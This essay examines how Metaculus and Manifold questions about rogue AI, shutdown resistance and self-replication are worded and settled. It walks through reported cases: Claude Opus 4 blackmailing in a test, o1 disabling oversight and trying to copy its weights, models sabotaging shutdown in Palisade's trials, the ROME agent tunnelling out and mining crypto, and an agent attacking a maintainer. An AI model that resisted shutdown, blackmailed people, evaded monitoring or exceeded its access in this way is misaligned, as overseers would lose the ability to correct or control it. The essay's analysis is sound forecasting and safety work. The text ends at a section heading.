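# How Metaculus and Manifold have worded and settled questions about AI going rogue or escaping

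## How questions are written and settled on the two platforms

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public forecast events and later see how well they did. Both host questions on whether an AI system will go rogue by copying itself to other machines, breaking out of its developers' control, resisting shutdown or otherwise acting against human instructions. A percentage on such a question means little unless the reader knows how the question is worded and who will settle it, and both vary a good deal. The wording ranges from a loose one-line title to paragraphs of strict conditions.

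The questions often use terms from AI testing. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a model should stay during a test. Exfiltration means moving data or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, out of a system without permission. It is called self-exfiltration when a model moves its own weights. Self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other machines. Elicited behaviour is behaviour that researchers set out to provoke, for instance by giving a model a goal and then telling it that it will soon be shut down, rather than behaviour that arises in ordinary use. If a question's author doesn't specify whether elicited behaviour counts, much of the question is left open to interpretation.

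A forecasting question has a title, a deadline and resolution criteria, which state what must happen for the question to settle YES or NO. Many questions also have fine print that defines terms and covers edge cases in advance. Forecasting stops on the close date, and someone then compares events with the criteria. Small wording choices can decide the result. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the betting site Polymarket had to settle a market on whether the US would invade. The criteria required an offensive intended to establish control over Venezuelan territory, and the market resolved NO. Scott Alexander, who recounts the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, treats it as honest ambiguity more than as a failure of the system, writing that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand."

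### Metaculus: reviewed questions, staff rulings

Forecasters on Metaculus state a probability directly, and the site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters stake no money, but they earn scores and, in some tournaments, prizes.

Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a question, but volunteer moderators review it before it opens. Under the platform's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, writers should define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, consider borderline cases, and leave as little as possible to the discretion of whoever settles the question. Moderators normally reject anything that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. Writers should also apply the Clairvoyance Test of Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, which asks whether a genuine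 clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had been met. One of the platform's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because there is no settled way to tell one type of AI goal from another. The suggested remedy is to ask several narrower, testable questions.

In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus adds that the headline should be neither broader nor narrower than the criteria. It also says that the outcome should not depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure resort to vague language. A question that required a laboratory to admit that its model had "escaped" would have this problem.

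Only Metaculus administrators can settle public questions, not the moderators who approve them or the users who write them. They follow the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, and normally disregard the background text. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question does not make clear how they should resolve it, an option Metaculus introduced in April 2023. Nobody receives a score in either case.

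Metaculus administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens or when the added detail does not change the meaning much, because a late change can hurt people who forecast based on the earlier reading. A complaint made after a question closes needs stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem earlier. Administrators can also correct a wrong settlement, but in tournaments a correction generally does not change the prizes, under rules last modified on June 13, 2025.

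### Manifold: the author as judge

Anyone can open a market on Manifold without prior review, and the creator normally settles it. James, one of the site's three founders, described the aim as a Twitter for prediction markets. Traders buy and sell shares with play money called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so a price of Ṁ0.75 implies a 75% chance.

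Manifold's creators may use their own judgment, which allows markets on matters of taste that Metaculus would reject. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators must clarify criteria that are vague or that events have made outdated, and must not exploit loopholes in their own markets. If an outcome lies between YES and NO, the creator can settle the market at a percentage. At 75%, each YES share pays Ṁ0.75. Manifold recommends a full YES or NO unless there is a good reason to use a percentage.

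An N/A settlement cancels the market. Traders get their mana back, but those who sold at a profit before the end lose that profit, which sometimes puts them in debt. Creators could once resolve markets N/A themselves, but now only moderators and staff can. Manifold said in an announcement reproduced on Astral Codex Ten that it removed the option for creators in the typical case to limit abuse by traders who cashed out gains that a later N/A would take back.

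Moderators also step in when a creator disappears. Manifold tells them to treat a creator as active if the creator has bet, commented or opened a market in the past two weeks. If the answer is obvious, a moderator may settle an inactive creator's market at once, but must write to an active creator and wait a day before settling theirs. If the criteria are ambiguous, the moderator should try to get a ruling from the creator, even if that takes a couple of months. If the creator gives no ruling, three moderators must all agree that the case leans far enough one way. Otherwise, the market resolves to N/A.

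A ruling the creator has already made is harder to overturn. Moderators may correct one that everybody agrees contradicts the criteria, and they can intervene against fraud. They leave a poor but defensible ruling in place, though they may comment on it. In practice, this gives the creator of a loosely worded market wide discretion, because loose wording makes most rulings defensible.

### A renaming or a shutdown?

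One market outside the rogue-AI group illustrates these rules. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluated AI systems. Before the 2024 election, a Manifold user opened a market titled "If elected, will Trump shut down the US AI Safety Institute in 2025?" A trader asked whether it mattered who shut the institute down and how. The creator agreed that tracing the decision to Trump could be contentious and rewrote the title. Under the new title, which begins *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute ...*, the market depends only on whether somebody announces the closure during 2025. The creator added that a budget passed by Congress with no money for the institute in a future year would count as an announcement, but a presidential budget request would not.

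That did not cover what happened in June 2025, when the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Traders had asked how a renaming would count, and one argued that the institute had in effect ceased to exist because its director had left for the AI company Anthropic and the White House wanted to cut NIST's budget. The thread contains no answer from the creator on this point.

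After the year ended, a trader asked the moderators to step in and suggested NO, since nobody had announced a shutdown, or N/A if the reorganisation was too ambiguous. On January 21, 2026, a moderator settled the market, which had 65 traders, as NO because it looked like "a reform/restructure of the same org". A trader objected to a moderator making a subjective call. The trader said that the new institute was arguably not about safety, which would fit the spirit of a YES, and that the moderator should wait for the creator or resolve N/A. Another user replied that much of CAISI's work was the same as before and quoted its mission, which covers voluntary standards, agreements with developers, and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

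NO is easy to defend on the text, because the title required somebody to announce a shutdown. The moderator instead reasoned that the old and new bodies were the same organisation, and on that point the objector had a real argument. Under the instructions, one moderator could settle an absent creator's market alone if the answer was obvious, but three had to agree if it was open to interpretation. The thread shows one opinion and no vote. The moderator who took up the market was also the person deciding whether the answer was obvious, and therefore which procedure applied.

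### What a price measures

Traders in that market had two things to forecast: what would happen to the institute, and what somebody would later call it. The same holds for every market. Let E be the event that the title describes in its ordinary sense. Then the chance of a YES settlement is

P(YES) = P(E)·P(YES|E) + P(not E)·P(YES|not E)

Here P(YES|E) is the chance of a YES ruling if the event happens, and P(YES|not E) is the chance of a YES ruling if it does not (a false YES). Traders' payouts depend on the ruling, so the price should follow P(YES), which depends only partly on P(E).

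Suppose that P(E) = 0.3 and P(YES|E) = 0.8, so that one real event in five still settles as NO, perhaps because the proof stays secret. If the chance of a YES when no event has occurred is 0.1, the price should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. This is close to the true 0.3 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If that chance is instead 0.4, because the wording is loose or the creator is too quick to settle on YES, the price should be 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, which is 21 points higher even though nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

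Inferring P(E) from a price is therefore risky. Someone who sees a price of 0.52 and assumes careful rulings, with a 0.1 chance of a false YES, will calculate P(E) as (0.52 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.6, twice the real value. The problem is worst for rare events. If P(E) is 0.02 and the chance of a false YES is 0.1, the price should be 0.016 + 0.098 = 0.114, and about 86% of that comes from the chance of a mistaken ruling.

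Strict wording has the opposite effect, because it lowers both the chance of a false YES and P(YES|E), the chance that the question settles YES if the event happens. Metaculus warns that a high burden of proof, or the amount of research needed to find the evidence, can tip a question towards NO. A low forecast on such a question may reflect doubt that anyone could prove the event as much as doubt that it will occur.

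The possibility that a market will be cancelled, or resolved N/A, also distorts its price. A trader who pays price p for a YES share gets p back if the market resolves N/A, so the break-even price is P(YES) / (1 − P(N/A)). Suppose again that P(E) = 0.3 and that the market always resolves YES if the event happens, but that half the time when it doesn't happen, a dispute over wording leads to N/A. The price should then be 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev gives an example of how a creator could abuse these refunds. The creator bets heavily that aliens will land by Christmas, and when none arrive, points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens and proposes to give everyone their money back. From this, dreev concludes that N/A should be equally likely whether or not the event happens. For ambiguous outcomes,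 dreev prefers to resolve the market to a percentage.

A Metaculus forecaster faces much the same arithmetic, since scores also follow the ruling and annulled questions drop out.

### Loose questions and panels of judges

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, guessed in 2024 that 66% of AI-related questions on Manifold and 33% of those on Metaculus were significantly ambiguous, meaning the ambiguity would change his own probability by more than ten percent. These figures are one heavy user's impressions. He wrote that most questions about AI test scores, for example, do not specify whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. Two of the three Manifold markets in which he had the most at stake depended on unspecified details. He proposed a separate feed for well-defined questions, chosen by user votes or by tracking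 which requests for clarification remained open.

Pfau found a similar problem in a professional forecasting study. One of its criteria concerned AI systems that could avoid deactivation "in the wild". He could not tell whether this meant renting servers from several cloud companies, so that new copies would replace any that were switched off, or infiltrating secured private computing clusters, which he thought was far harder. He thought this ambiguity could explain up to a tenfold difference between forecasters' probabilities.

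In a discussion under the LessWrong post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a member of Manifold's team defended letting creators settle their own questions. The team member agreed that ambiguity drove some users away, but was not yet convinced that it was a big enough problem to redesign the site around.

Another response is to appoint better judges instead of trying to write complete rules. Many questions in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, refer to a "resolution council", a panel that would use its own judgment where no other source could settle the matter. The list also includes the question of how likely the first model trained with ten or more times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet, but marks it as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. An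 earlier scheme, the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council*, recruited volunteers with technical expertise in AI to settle hard questions for any forecasting project that asked.

For questions it considers potentially among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus names one or more people in the resolution criteria to choose the answer that best fits the question. It may replace anyone who is unavailable.

With a panel, a question's creator doesn't have to foresee everything, and the panel can inspect evidence that a busy creator would skip. But traders still have to forecast how the panel will judge. In a comment on the Manifold post on N/A, the user Eliza raised a problem that applies to any substitute judge. When moderators take over a market that was meant to depend on an absent creator's opinion, it is unclear whether they should rule as the creator would have or use their own judgment.

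## The market on a public "rogue AI" incident by 2029

The Manifold user vluzko created the market *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* It resolves YES if any major AI not trained to cause harm causes significant harm, or attempts to, and this becomes public. A creator's discretion matters most when criteria are as broad as these, which set no damage threshold and don't name anyone who must confirm the event.

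### The terms

vluzko reads "attempts" liberally, on the grounds that many models have no meaningful agency. The illustration is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that starts advising people not to install security updates on their phones. This would count even though the LLM has no plan. YES traders therefore don't need to prove intent, which is usually the hardest thing to prove about a model. The cost is that almost any harmful output starts to look like an attempt.

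"Major" means close to the state of the art, regardless of popularity or market share. In an update on April 2, 2023, vluzko counted GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and possibly Google's Bard, and thought some unreleased systems would probably qualify too. GPT-3.5 was already a generation behind GPT-4, so a system can be somewhat behind the best and still count. But the list dates from the spring of 2023, and a model no better than GPT-4 would be far from the state of the art by 2026. The market also covers AI systems other than LLMs.

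The title specifies a public incident, but the criteria also let vluzko use private information if it is legal to do so. In practice this can only raise the chance of a YES, and traders might have to accept a ruling whose basis they can't check. The criteria don't define "significant", so traders have to infer its meaning from the examples.

### Harmful goals or unexpected skill

vluzko gives three examples of incidents that would count:

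- A computer assistant writes and installs a rootkit (malware that hides deep in an operating system) that will switch the assistant back on if anybody turns it off.
- A large-scale chatbot produces output that allows arbitrary code, meaning any commands at all, to run on the servers that host it. vluzko notes that people would call this hacking its way out of the box, but avoids the phrase so as not to credit LLMs with explicit plans.
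- A chatbot blackmails users with information they have submitted, and has the ability to follow through.

In the first two cases nobody has yet lost money or been hurt. Losing control of a machine is apparently harm enough.

One of the two non-examples is ChatGPT occasionally giving dumb advice that would be harmful if followed. The security-update case counts, even though it is also bad advice. The difference seems to be that the chatbot in that case keeps steering people the same way, while ChatGPT makes scattered mistakes, but vluzko doesn't say how many bad answers it would take for scattered mistakes to count as steering.

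In the other non-example, a graduate student deliberately trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes, and it then breaks out of one. That wouldn't count even if the AI went on to break out of a real sandbox, such as the one around a rented Amazon EC2 server. vluzko explains that the question is about "spontaneously developing harmful goals", not about a model that turns out much more capable than its makers intended.

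The student's case is easy because the same training supplied both the aim and the skill. But developers may instead train a model to be good at hacking in general, and it may then attack a target that nobody chose. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes such a case from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in search of test answers.

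The distinction also seems to conflict with the liberal reading of "attempts". vluzko doesn't require an LLM to have a plan, yet excludes the student's model because it hasn't developed a harmful goal of its own. The two are compatible if the test is whether training or an instruction supplied the harmful direction. If either did, the answer is NO; otherwise it is YES, even without a plan. Occasional dumb advice doesn't count because it has no consistent direction. vluzko never states this test, but it fits all of the listed cases.

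### Bing's threats, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI chatbot to its Bing search engine. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the chatbot searched users' Twitter feeds and threatened people who had tweeted about trying to probe its secrets. On February 16 the philosophy professor Seth Lazar posted a screen recording of one exchange. The chatbot told him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", then deleted its messages, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

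The incident easily meets most of the conditions. The model came from a leading developer, nobody had trained it to threaten people, and Lazar made the exchange public himself. The outcome depends on the clause in the blackmail example about the ability to follow through. The computer scientist David Krueger, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, recalls the episode in a Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here* (2026). He writes that most people weren't too worried because they knew the chatbot couldn't really do what it threatened.

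A YES trader could reply that this clause is part of one example, not the criteria. An attempt can fail, and vluzko promised to read the word liberally. A NO trader could point out that the chatbot listed things it claimed it could do but, in the quoted words, demanded nothing in return, which makes the message a threat but not quite blackmail.

Microsoft explained that Bing was prone to being derailed in chats of 15 or more questions, and soon limited users to five queries per session, My Modern Met reported. This is limited support for NO, because under vluzko's reading a malfunction without a plan can still be an attempt. The ability clause is a better argument and makes NO the stronger side, because the clause seems meant to exclude empty threats. vluzko's update came six weeks after Lazar's post and does not mention Bing.

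### Claude Opus 4 in a test, May 2025

Something close to the blackmail example happened two years later, but in a simulation. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values.

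The news was public by the day after the release, when Fortune published *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025). Opus 4 was plainly a major AI. The case depends on whether an attempt to harm somebody who doesn't exist counts as an attempt to cause significant harm. The criteria contain no clause on elicited behaviour.

A trader holding YES can cite considerable evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a fuller account of this research, states that the company never instructed any model to blackmail. It tested 16 models from several developers, and in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed in 96% of runs. The models did not blackmail when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic also asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test before acting, and it misbehaved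 more when it stated that the situation was real, which makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting. The model could also send emails within the simulation, so it had the means to follow through.

A trader holding NO could cite the same pages. No real person was at risk, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. It had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also found no coherent hidden goals, which matters if the market is about models that spontaneously develop harmful ones. The word "incident" in the market's title also fits poorly with a result that researchers set out to obtain.

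The market's wording doesn't settle this dispute. The student non-example excludes behaviour that somebody trained into a model. Anthropic did not train Opus 4 to blackmail anyone, but it did build a situation in which blackmail was the only way to avoid replacement, and vluzko's criteria don't cover that case. Moderators would probably let either ruling stand, since both would be defensible.

### Two cases outside the laboratory's script, early 2026

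ROME, an open-source agent model from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, broke security rules without being prompted to. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at times when the agent was calling tools and running code. Once, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that can let an outside machine back in past the firewall. It also diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them. The episode became widely known only months later, when outlets such as Semafor, in *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), reported it on March 9.

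The word "major" is the problem here. ROME scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Its developers say that it beats models of similar size and rivals some with over 100 billion parameters, but they don't say that it was close to the state of the art. A NO trader could rely on that alone, or add that some stolen computing time is not significant harm. The account also describes the logs without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot rule out an intruder.

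YES traders could reply that a model other than ROME may have opened the tunnel. The account of the incident appears in the report's section on training data and begins with the team generating example runs. According to another part of the report, stronger "teacher" models, including Claude, generated many of the runs from which ROME learned. If one of those models opened the tunnel, the "major" condition could be met. But in the same account the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME was responsible. The published evidence doesn't prove that the condition was met, so NO is the safer reading, although this is the best case so far on spontaneity.

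The other case from those months involved a real victim, a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib. He rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision, and as a real-world warning sign. Unlike Bing, the agent followed through. But it ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a separate model tools and permissions, so whether a "major AI" was involved depends on which model its owner had connected. Whether the aim was spontaneous depends on the owner's instructions. If the model was a leading one and the owner had not asked for the attack, this would be a stronger case for YES than anything Anthropic produced in a simulation.

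There is no known ruling by vluzko on any of these incidents through June 2026, and there are no known comments from traders about them. The market was still open on July 12, 2025, seven weeks after the Opus 4 result, but that doesn't amount to a ruling against the result, since vluzko may not have considered it.

### What 89% meant

On that day the market stood at 89%, with 44 traders. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 53% chance the same day that AI would directly cause $1 billion in damage by the end of 2028, counting each death as $10 million. That market counts plain mistakes as well as rogue behaviour. Even if every billion-dollar incident also counted as a rogue one, such incidents would account for at most 53 of the 89 points. If both probabilities are taken at face value, at least 36 points must come from rogue incidents that do less damage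 or none.

The price can be high even if traders don't expect any single clear-cut case. Suppose they foresee ten borderline incidents before the deadline, each with a 20% chance of persuading vluzko. If the rulings are independent, the chance of at least one YES is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the rulings are unlikely to be independent, because one person makes them all. A creator who rejects one laboratory simulation will probably reject the next for the same reason. In the extreme case where all ten incidents get the same ruling, the chance of a YES is only 20%. Much of the price therefore depends on what traders believe about vluzko's standards, which they had to judge from five short examples and one update.

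The timing also favours YES, because a single incident can settle the market early but a NO resolution has to wait until the deadline. Later safety improvements do not undo an earlier attempt. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but this would make no difference if vluzko decided that the 2025 result had already met the criteria.

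The price may understate how likely traders thought a YES was. A trader certain of YES could make only about 12% by buying at 89%, and might wait more than three years for it. With so little to gain, few traders would bother to push the price higher.

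## The market on an AI resisting shutdown before the end of 2024

A Manifold user called cash spelled out the resolution criteria in much more detail than vluzko did. *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* would resolve YES if there was good evidence that an AI system had autonomously taken concrete steps to resist a shutdown in the real world before the end of 2024. Otherwise it would resolve NO on January 1, 2025. The resistance did not have to cause any harm, so a model that delayed its shutdown by ten minutes could have been enough. cash credited the question to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, but there is no known copy of Wildeford's original.

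### The five tests

cash promised to settle the market by "my best judgement", then listed the considerations that would guide it. They amount to five tests:

- The incident must be known. Either the relevant experts widely accept that it happened, even if the details stay private, or the evidence is compelling in itself, even if few people have seen it. A certainty of about 90% is enough.
- The evidence must point specifically to resistance to shutdown. The best evidence would be a scratchpad (the text in which a model reasons before acting) that records an intention to resist, followed by the act. A model that abruptly turned on its user after learning of a coming shutdown would probably also pass.
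- The steps must be concrete, meaning deliberate actions that worked, or had a plausible chance of working, against intelligent humans. A model that writes about resisting but never acts on it fails.
- The shutdown must be a real one, not part of a simulation.
- The system must act autonomously. Resistance that comes from explicit programming or prompting, or from researchers trying to elicit it, doesn't count.

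The 90% figure applies to the quality of the evidence. For the other tests, cash gave no number and asked only that the fit be clear enough. An incident has to pass all five tests. A trader who is 90% sure that an incident passes each test, and who treats the tests as independent, should be only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, sure that it passes them all. To be 90% sure overall, that trader would need to be about 98% sure of each. In practice the tests overlap, because a good log of a model's reasoning would help show that an incident passes several of them, so the right figure is between 59% and 90%.

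cash gave three examples that would count. In the first, a major news organisation confirms that a consumer drone running an LLM ran away because it had learned that its owner meant to switch it off. In the second, a credible researcher produces videos or chat logs of a chatbot that, in the course of normal prompts, tricked the researcher into running malicious code that kept the chat from ending. The third is a press release in which a major lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, claims that two AI systems acted together to resist shutdown during normal research and development, so long as people widely accept the claim.

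So a lab's statement could settle the market without any published logs, but only if it gave enough detail. If OpenAI announced that a system had "resisted shutdown" and left it unclear whether the system had acted autonomously or taken concrete steps, cash wrote, the question would be "liable to not resolve". This is consistent with Metaculus's advice that an outcome shouldn't depend on someone's choice of phrase, but cash's own phrase is unclear. It probably means that the market would resolve NO, as it was supposed to in every case that didn't qualify for YES. But a Manifold trader could also take it to mean N/A, which anyone holding YES shares would prefer because N/A comes with a refund.

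### Rumours, pleas and a drone that attacks its operator

The four examples that don't count are all kinds of stories that spread easily. A chatbot that begs its user not to end the conversation fails on concreteness, since the user can close the window. Rumours on Twitter that an AI resisted shutdown at some lab are too weak as evidence. A study designed to elicit resistance fails on autonomy, however dramatic the result. In the last example, a military drone attacks its operator and no further details are known. Here cash conceded that the attack might be resistance to shutdown but thought it could too easily be something else.

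A story much like the drone example had gone viral in June 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing and operations, had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in the UK in May, and the society published a summary. According to Navy Times (2023), Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI drone had to find and destroy air defences while a human gave or withheld final permission to strike. The drone killed the operator for getting in the way of its mission. When its trainers took points off for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to call it off.

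On June 2 an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called the outcome plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not verify what simulations the Air Force may have run, but found no evidence that the incident had occurred as first described.

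In cash's example, a real attack has an unknown motive, whereas Hamilton supplied a complete motive for an attack that never happened. Even that motive fits the market badly, because the operator was vetoing strikes, not switching the drone off. A YES trader might argue that destroying the only channel for a stop order amounts to resisting shutdown. That would be a stretch, and the story would fail the market's other tests anyway.

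The evidence looked credible until the denial, because the speaker was in charge of the Air Force's AI testing and a professional society had published his words. Full Fact notes, however, that experts who spoke to the BBC were "very sceptical". A market creator who asked only whether the incident was known might have resolved the question YES a day too early. The real-world requirement would have prevented that, because even in the original version the drone attacked its operator only in a simulation.

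### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The most tempting case for resolving the market YES came less than four weeks before the deadline. On December 5, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for its reasoning model o1. The card summarised tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception. Apollo gave o1 a task to do by itself on a computer's command line and told it to pursue a specific goal strongly. During the task, o1 found clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could switch to what they wanted, keep pursuing its assigned goal openly, or do so covertly, which Apollo calls scheming.

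In one scenario, Apollo led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and that acting on its goal would get it shut down. o1 tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. In another, o1 found memos describing it as misaligned and due to be replaced by a new model, and in 2% of cases it tried to exfiltrate its "weights" and overwrite the new model. The older GPT-4o did neither. When Apollo gave o1 a goal but didn't instruct it to pursue the goal strongly, o1 tried to disable oversight in less than 1% of cases.

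Many readers saw these results in simplified news reports. Tom's Guide ran the headline "OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape if it thinks it'll be shut down", which left out the rates of 5% and 2%. A week after the release, The Express Tribune's *New chatgpt model o1 caught lying, avoiding shutdown in safety tests* (2024) reported that the model tried to evade shutdown commands, but also mentioned the instruction to achieve its goals "at all costs".

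The results easily meet cash's requirement that the incident be known, since OpenAI published them. They arguably meet the shutdown requirement too, because both scenarios threatened o1 with being switched off or replaced. They fail the autonomy test because OpenAI describes the scenarios as specifically crafted to test o1's ability to scheme, and cash had listed a study meant to elicit resistance among the examples that don't count. They also fail the real-world test. OpenAI puts "weights" in quotation marks and writes of what o1 "believes to be its own oversight mechanisms", so the model was acting on fake targets. The results therefore fail the concreteness test as well, since acting on a fake target had no chance of preventing a real shutdown.

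A trader holding YES had two arguments left. First, o1 still occasionally disabled its oversight in the version without the strong instruction. This weakens the objection that the prompt made it do so, but Apollo had still built the situation to see whether o1 would scheme. Second, cash's third example accepts resistance during "normal research and development", and testing a model before release is a normal part of development. But when a general phrase conflicts with a specific exclusion, the specific one is the better guide to what cash meant, and the exclusion here describes the case almost word for word.

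cash resolved the market NO on January 1, 2025, with 36 traders. There are no known comments contesting the ruling and no known explanation of it from cash. The stakes were small, and the most successful trader made Ṁ204. On the evidence above, NO was right.

### Palisade's tests and the markets after 2024

A harder case came five months later, when Palisade Research had models from several companies solve basic maths problems. After the third problem, each model received a warning that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 414* that some OpenAI models avoided the shutdown by default, and some sabotaged the mechanism even when the prompt asked them to allow it. The fuller write-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that xAI's Grok 4 and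 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

These results come closer to passing cash's tests than Apollo's do. Nobody told the models to pursue a goal at all costs, and the task was dull. The models took action that worked within the test environment. A YES trader could argue that Palisade was observing the models' default behavior rather than eliciting it. I think most readers of cash's text would reject this argument, since the shutdown warning's only purpose was to see what the models would do. But the example about studies doesn't settle this case as clearly as it settles o1's.

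The cause of the behaviour is also in dispute. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports follow-up experiments in which models always complied once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority, even when they were told they would be wiped and replaced. They also complied when there was no unfinished task to protect. The paper attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions in an environment with conflicting goals, and considers a desire for self-preservation a less likely cause. The tests cash set never required self-preservation, so a model that blocked a shutdown to finish its maths problems could still count as resisting. But if the model was following its instructions as it understood them, the resistance came at least partly from the prompt, which counts against it under the autonomy test.

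There is no known direct successor to cash's market for 2025 or 2026, so there is no known ruling on Palisade's tests under the same wording. The most similar market is Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, by the user ProjectVictory, who took the idea from a columnist's forecast for that year. Two of its options concern incidents directly attributable to a misaligned agent. One requires a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, and the other requires a cybersecurity incident such as a leak of sensitive data. In an undated snapshot from before Palisade's first results, when the market had 20 traders, these options stood at 38% and 40%.

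ProjectVictory promised to be strict about both. Somebody would have to demonstrate unambiguously, without relying on speculation or rumours, that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developers intended. Palisade's tests would not qualify because they damaged nothing outside the test environment. The trader WilliamGunn objected that no incident would ever be that unambiguous, and that a NO would reflect the views of the person ruling more than events in the world. He suggested wording the options as "Will I believe that..." or relying on a public incident database, such as the OECD's. ProjectVictory agreed to monitor the databases but kept the strict standard.

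A later case shows how relying on the OECD's database might have worked. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models were given a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. The researchers wrote that the models deceived them, disabled the shutdown and exfiltrated weights to save their peer. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) classes this as a hazard and not an incident, since no harm had yet occurred. Traders could use that label as an outside judgment, but the explanation beneath it is marked "AI generated", so a market tied to it might replace its creator's judgment with an AI's. cash's tests would exclude the study as another staged experiment, but they leave open whether an AI that protects a different AI from shutdown in real use counts as resisting shutdown.

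Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is about whether people will shut down an AI for seeking power. It stood at 66% with 8 traders in an undated snapshot. Judging by the title, the market could resolve YES over an AI that let its developers switch it off without resisting, though such an AI would fail every one of cash's tests that concerns resistance.

### How much the tests constrain the judge

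cash kept the final say, and several of the tests need it. Somebody has to decide who the "relevant people" are, how many of them must accept a claim, and whether a plan had a plausible chance against intelligent humans. Two careful judges could disagree about Palisade.

The practical advantage of cash's criteria over vluzko's is that they left little room to disagree about o1. vluzko could defend either answer on Claude Opus 4's blackmail. If cash had ruled YES on o1, traders could have pointed to a listed example with the opposite answer and asked a moderator to step in. The worked examples probably help more than the abstract tests, because they commit the creator to an answer before any money or pride is at stake.

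The tests are clear, but they could easily miss a real case of resistance. A scratchpad that records an intention to resist would be cash's best evidence, but researchers mostly look for such records in staged experiments, which the autonomy test excludes. In ordinary use, an agent might block its own shutdown and its owner might think the software had crashed. If only one real case in four left evidence good enough to pass all five tests, a 20% chance of resistance would justify a price of 5%, assuming no false YES rulings.

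A panel such as the "resolution council" in *AI safety forecasting questions* could make the resolution depend less on one person's reading of "plausible" or "relevant". It would not supply the missing evidence, because a panel can only weigh incidents that somebody has noticed.

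## Questions on AI copying itself from machine to machine

It is hard to judge whether an AI tried to resist shutdown, because someone has to decide what it was trying to do. Questions about self-replication mostly avoid this problem. Two of the three main ones can be settled by counting computers. The third is only about when a model will be able to replicate, so a laboratory test could settle it.

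### A chain of three computers

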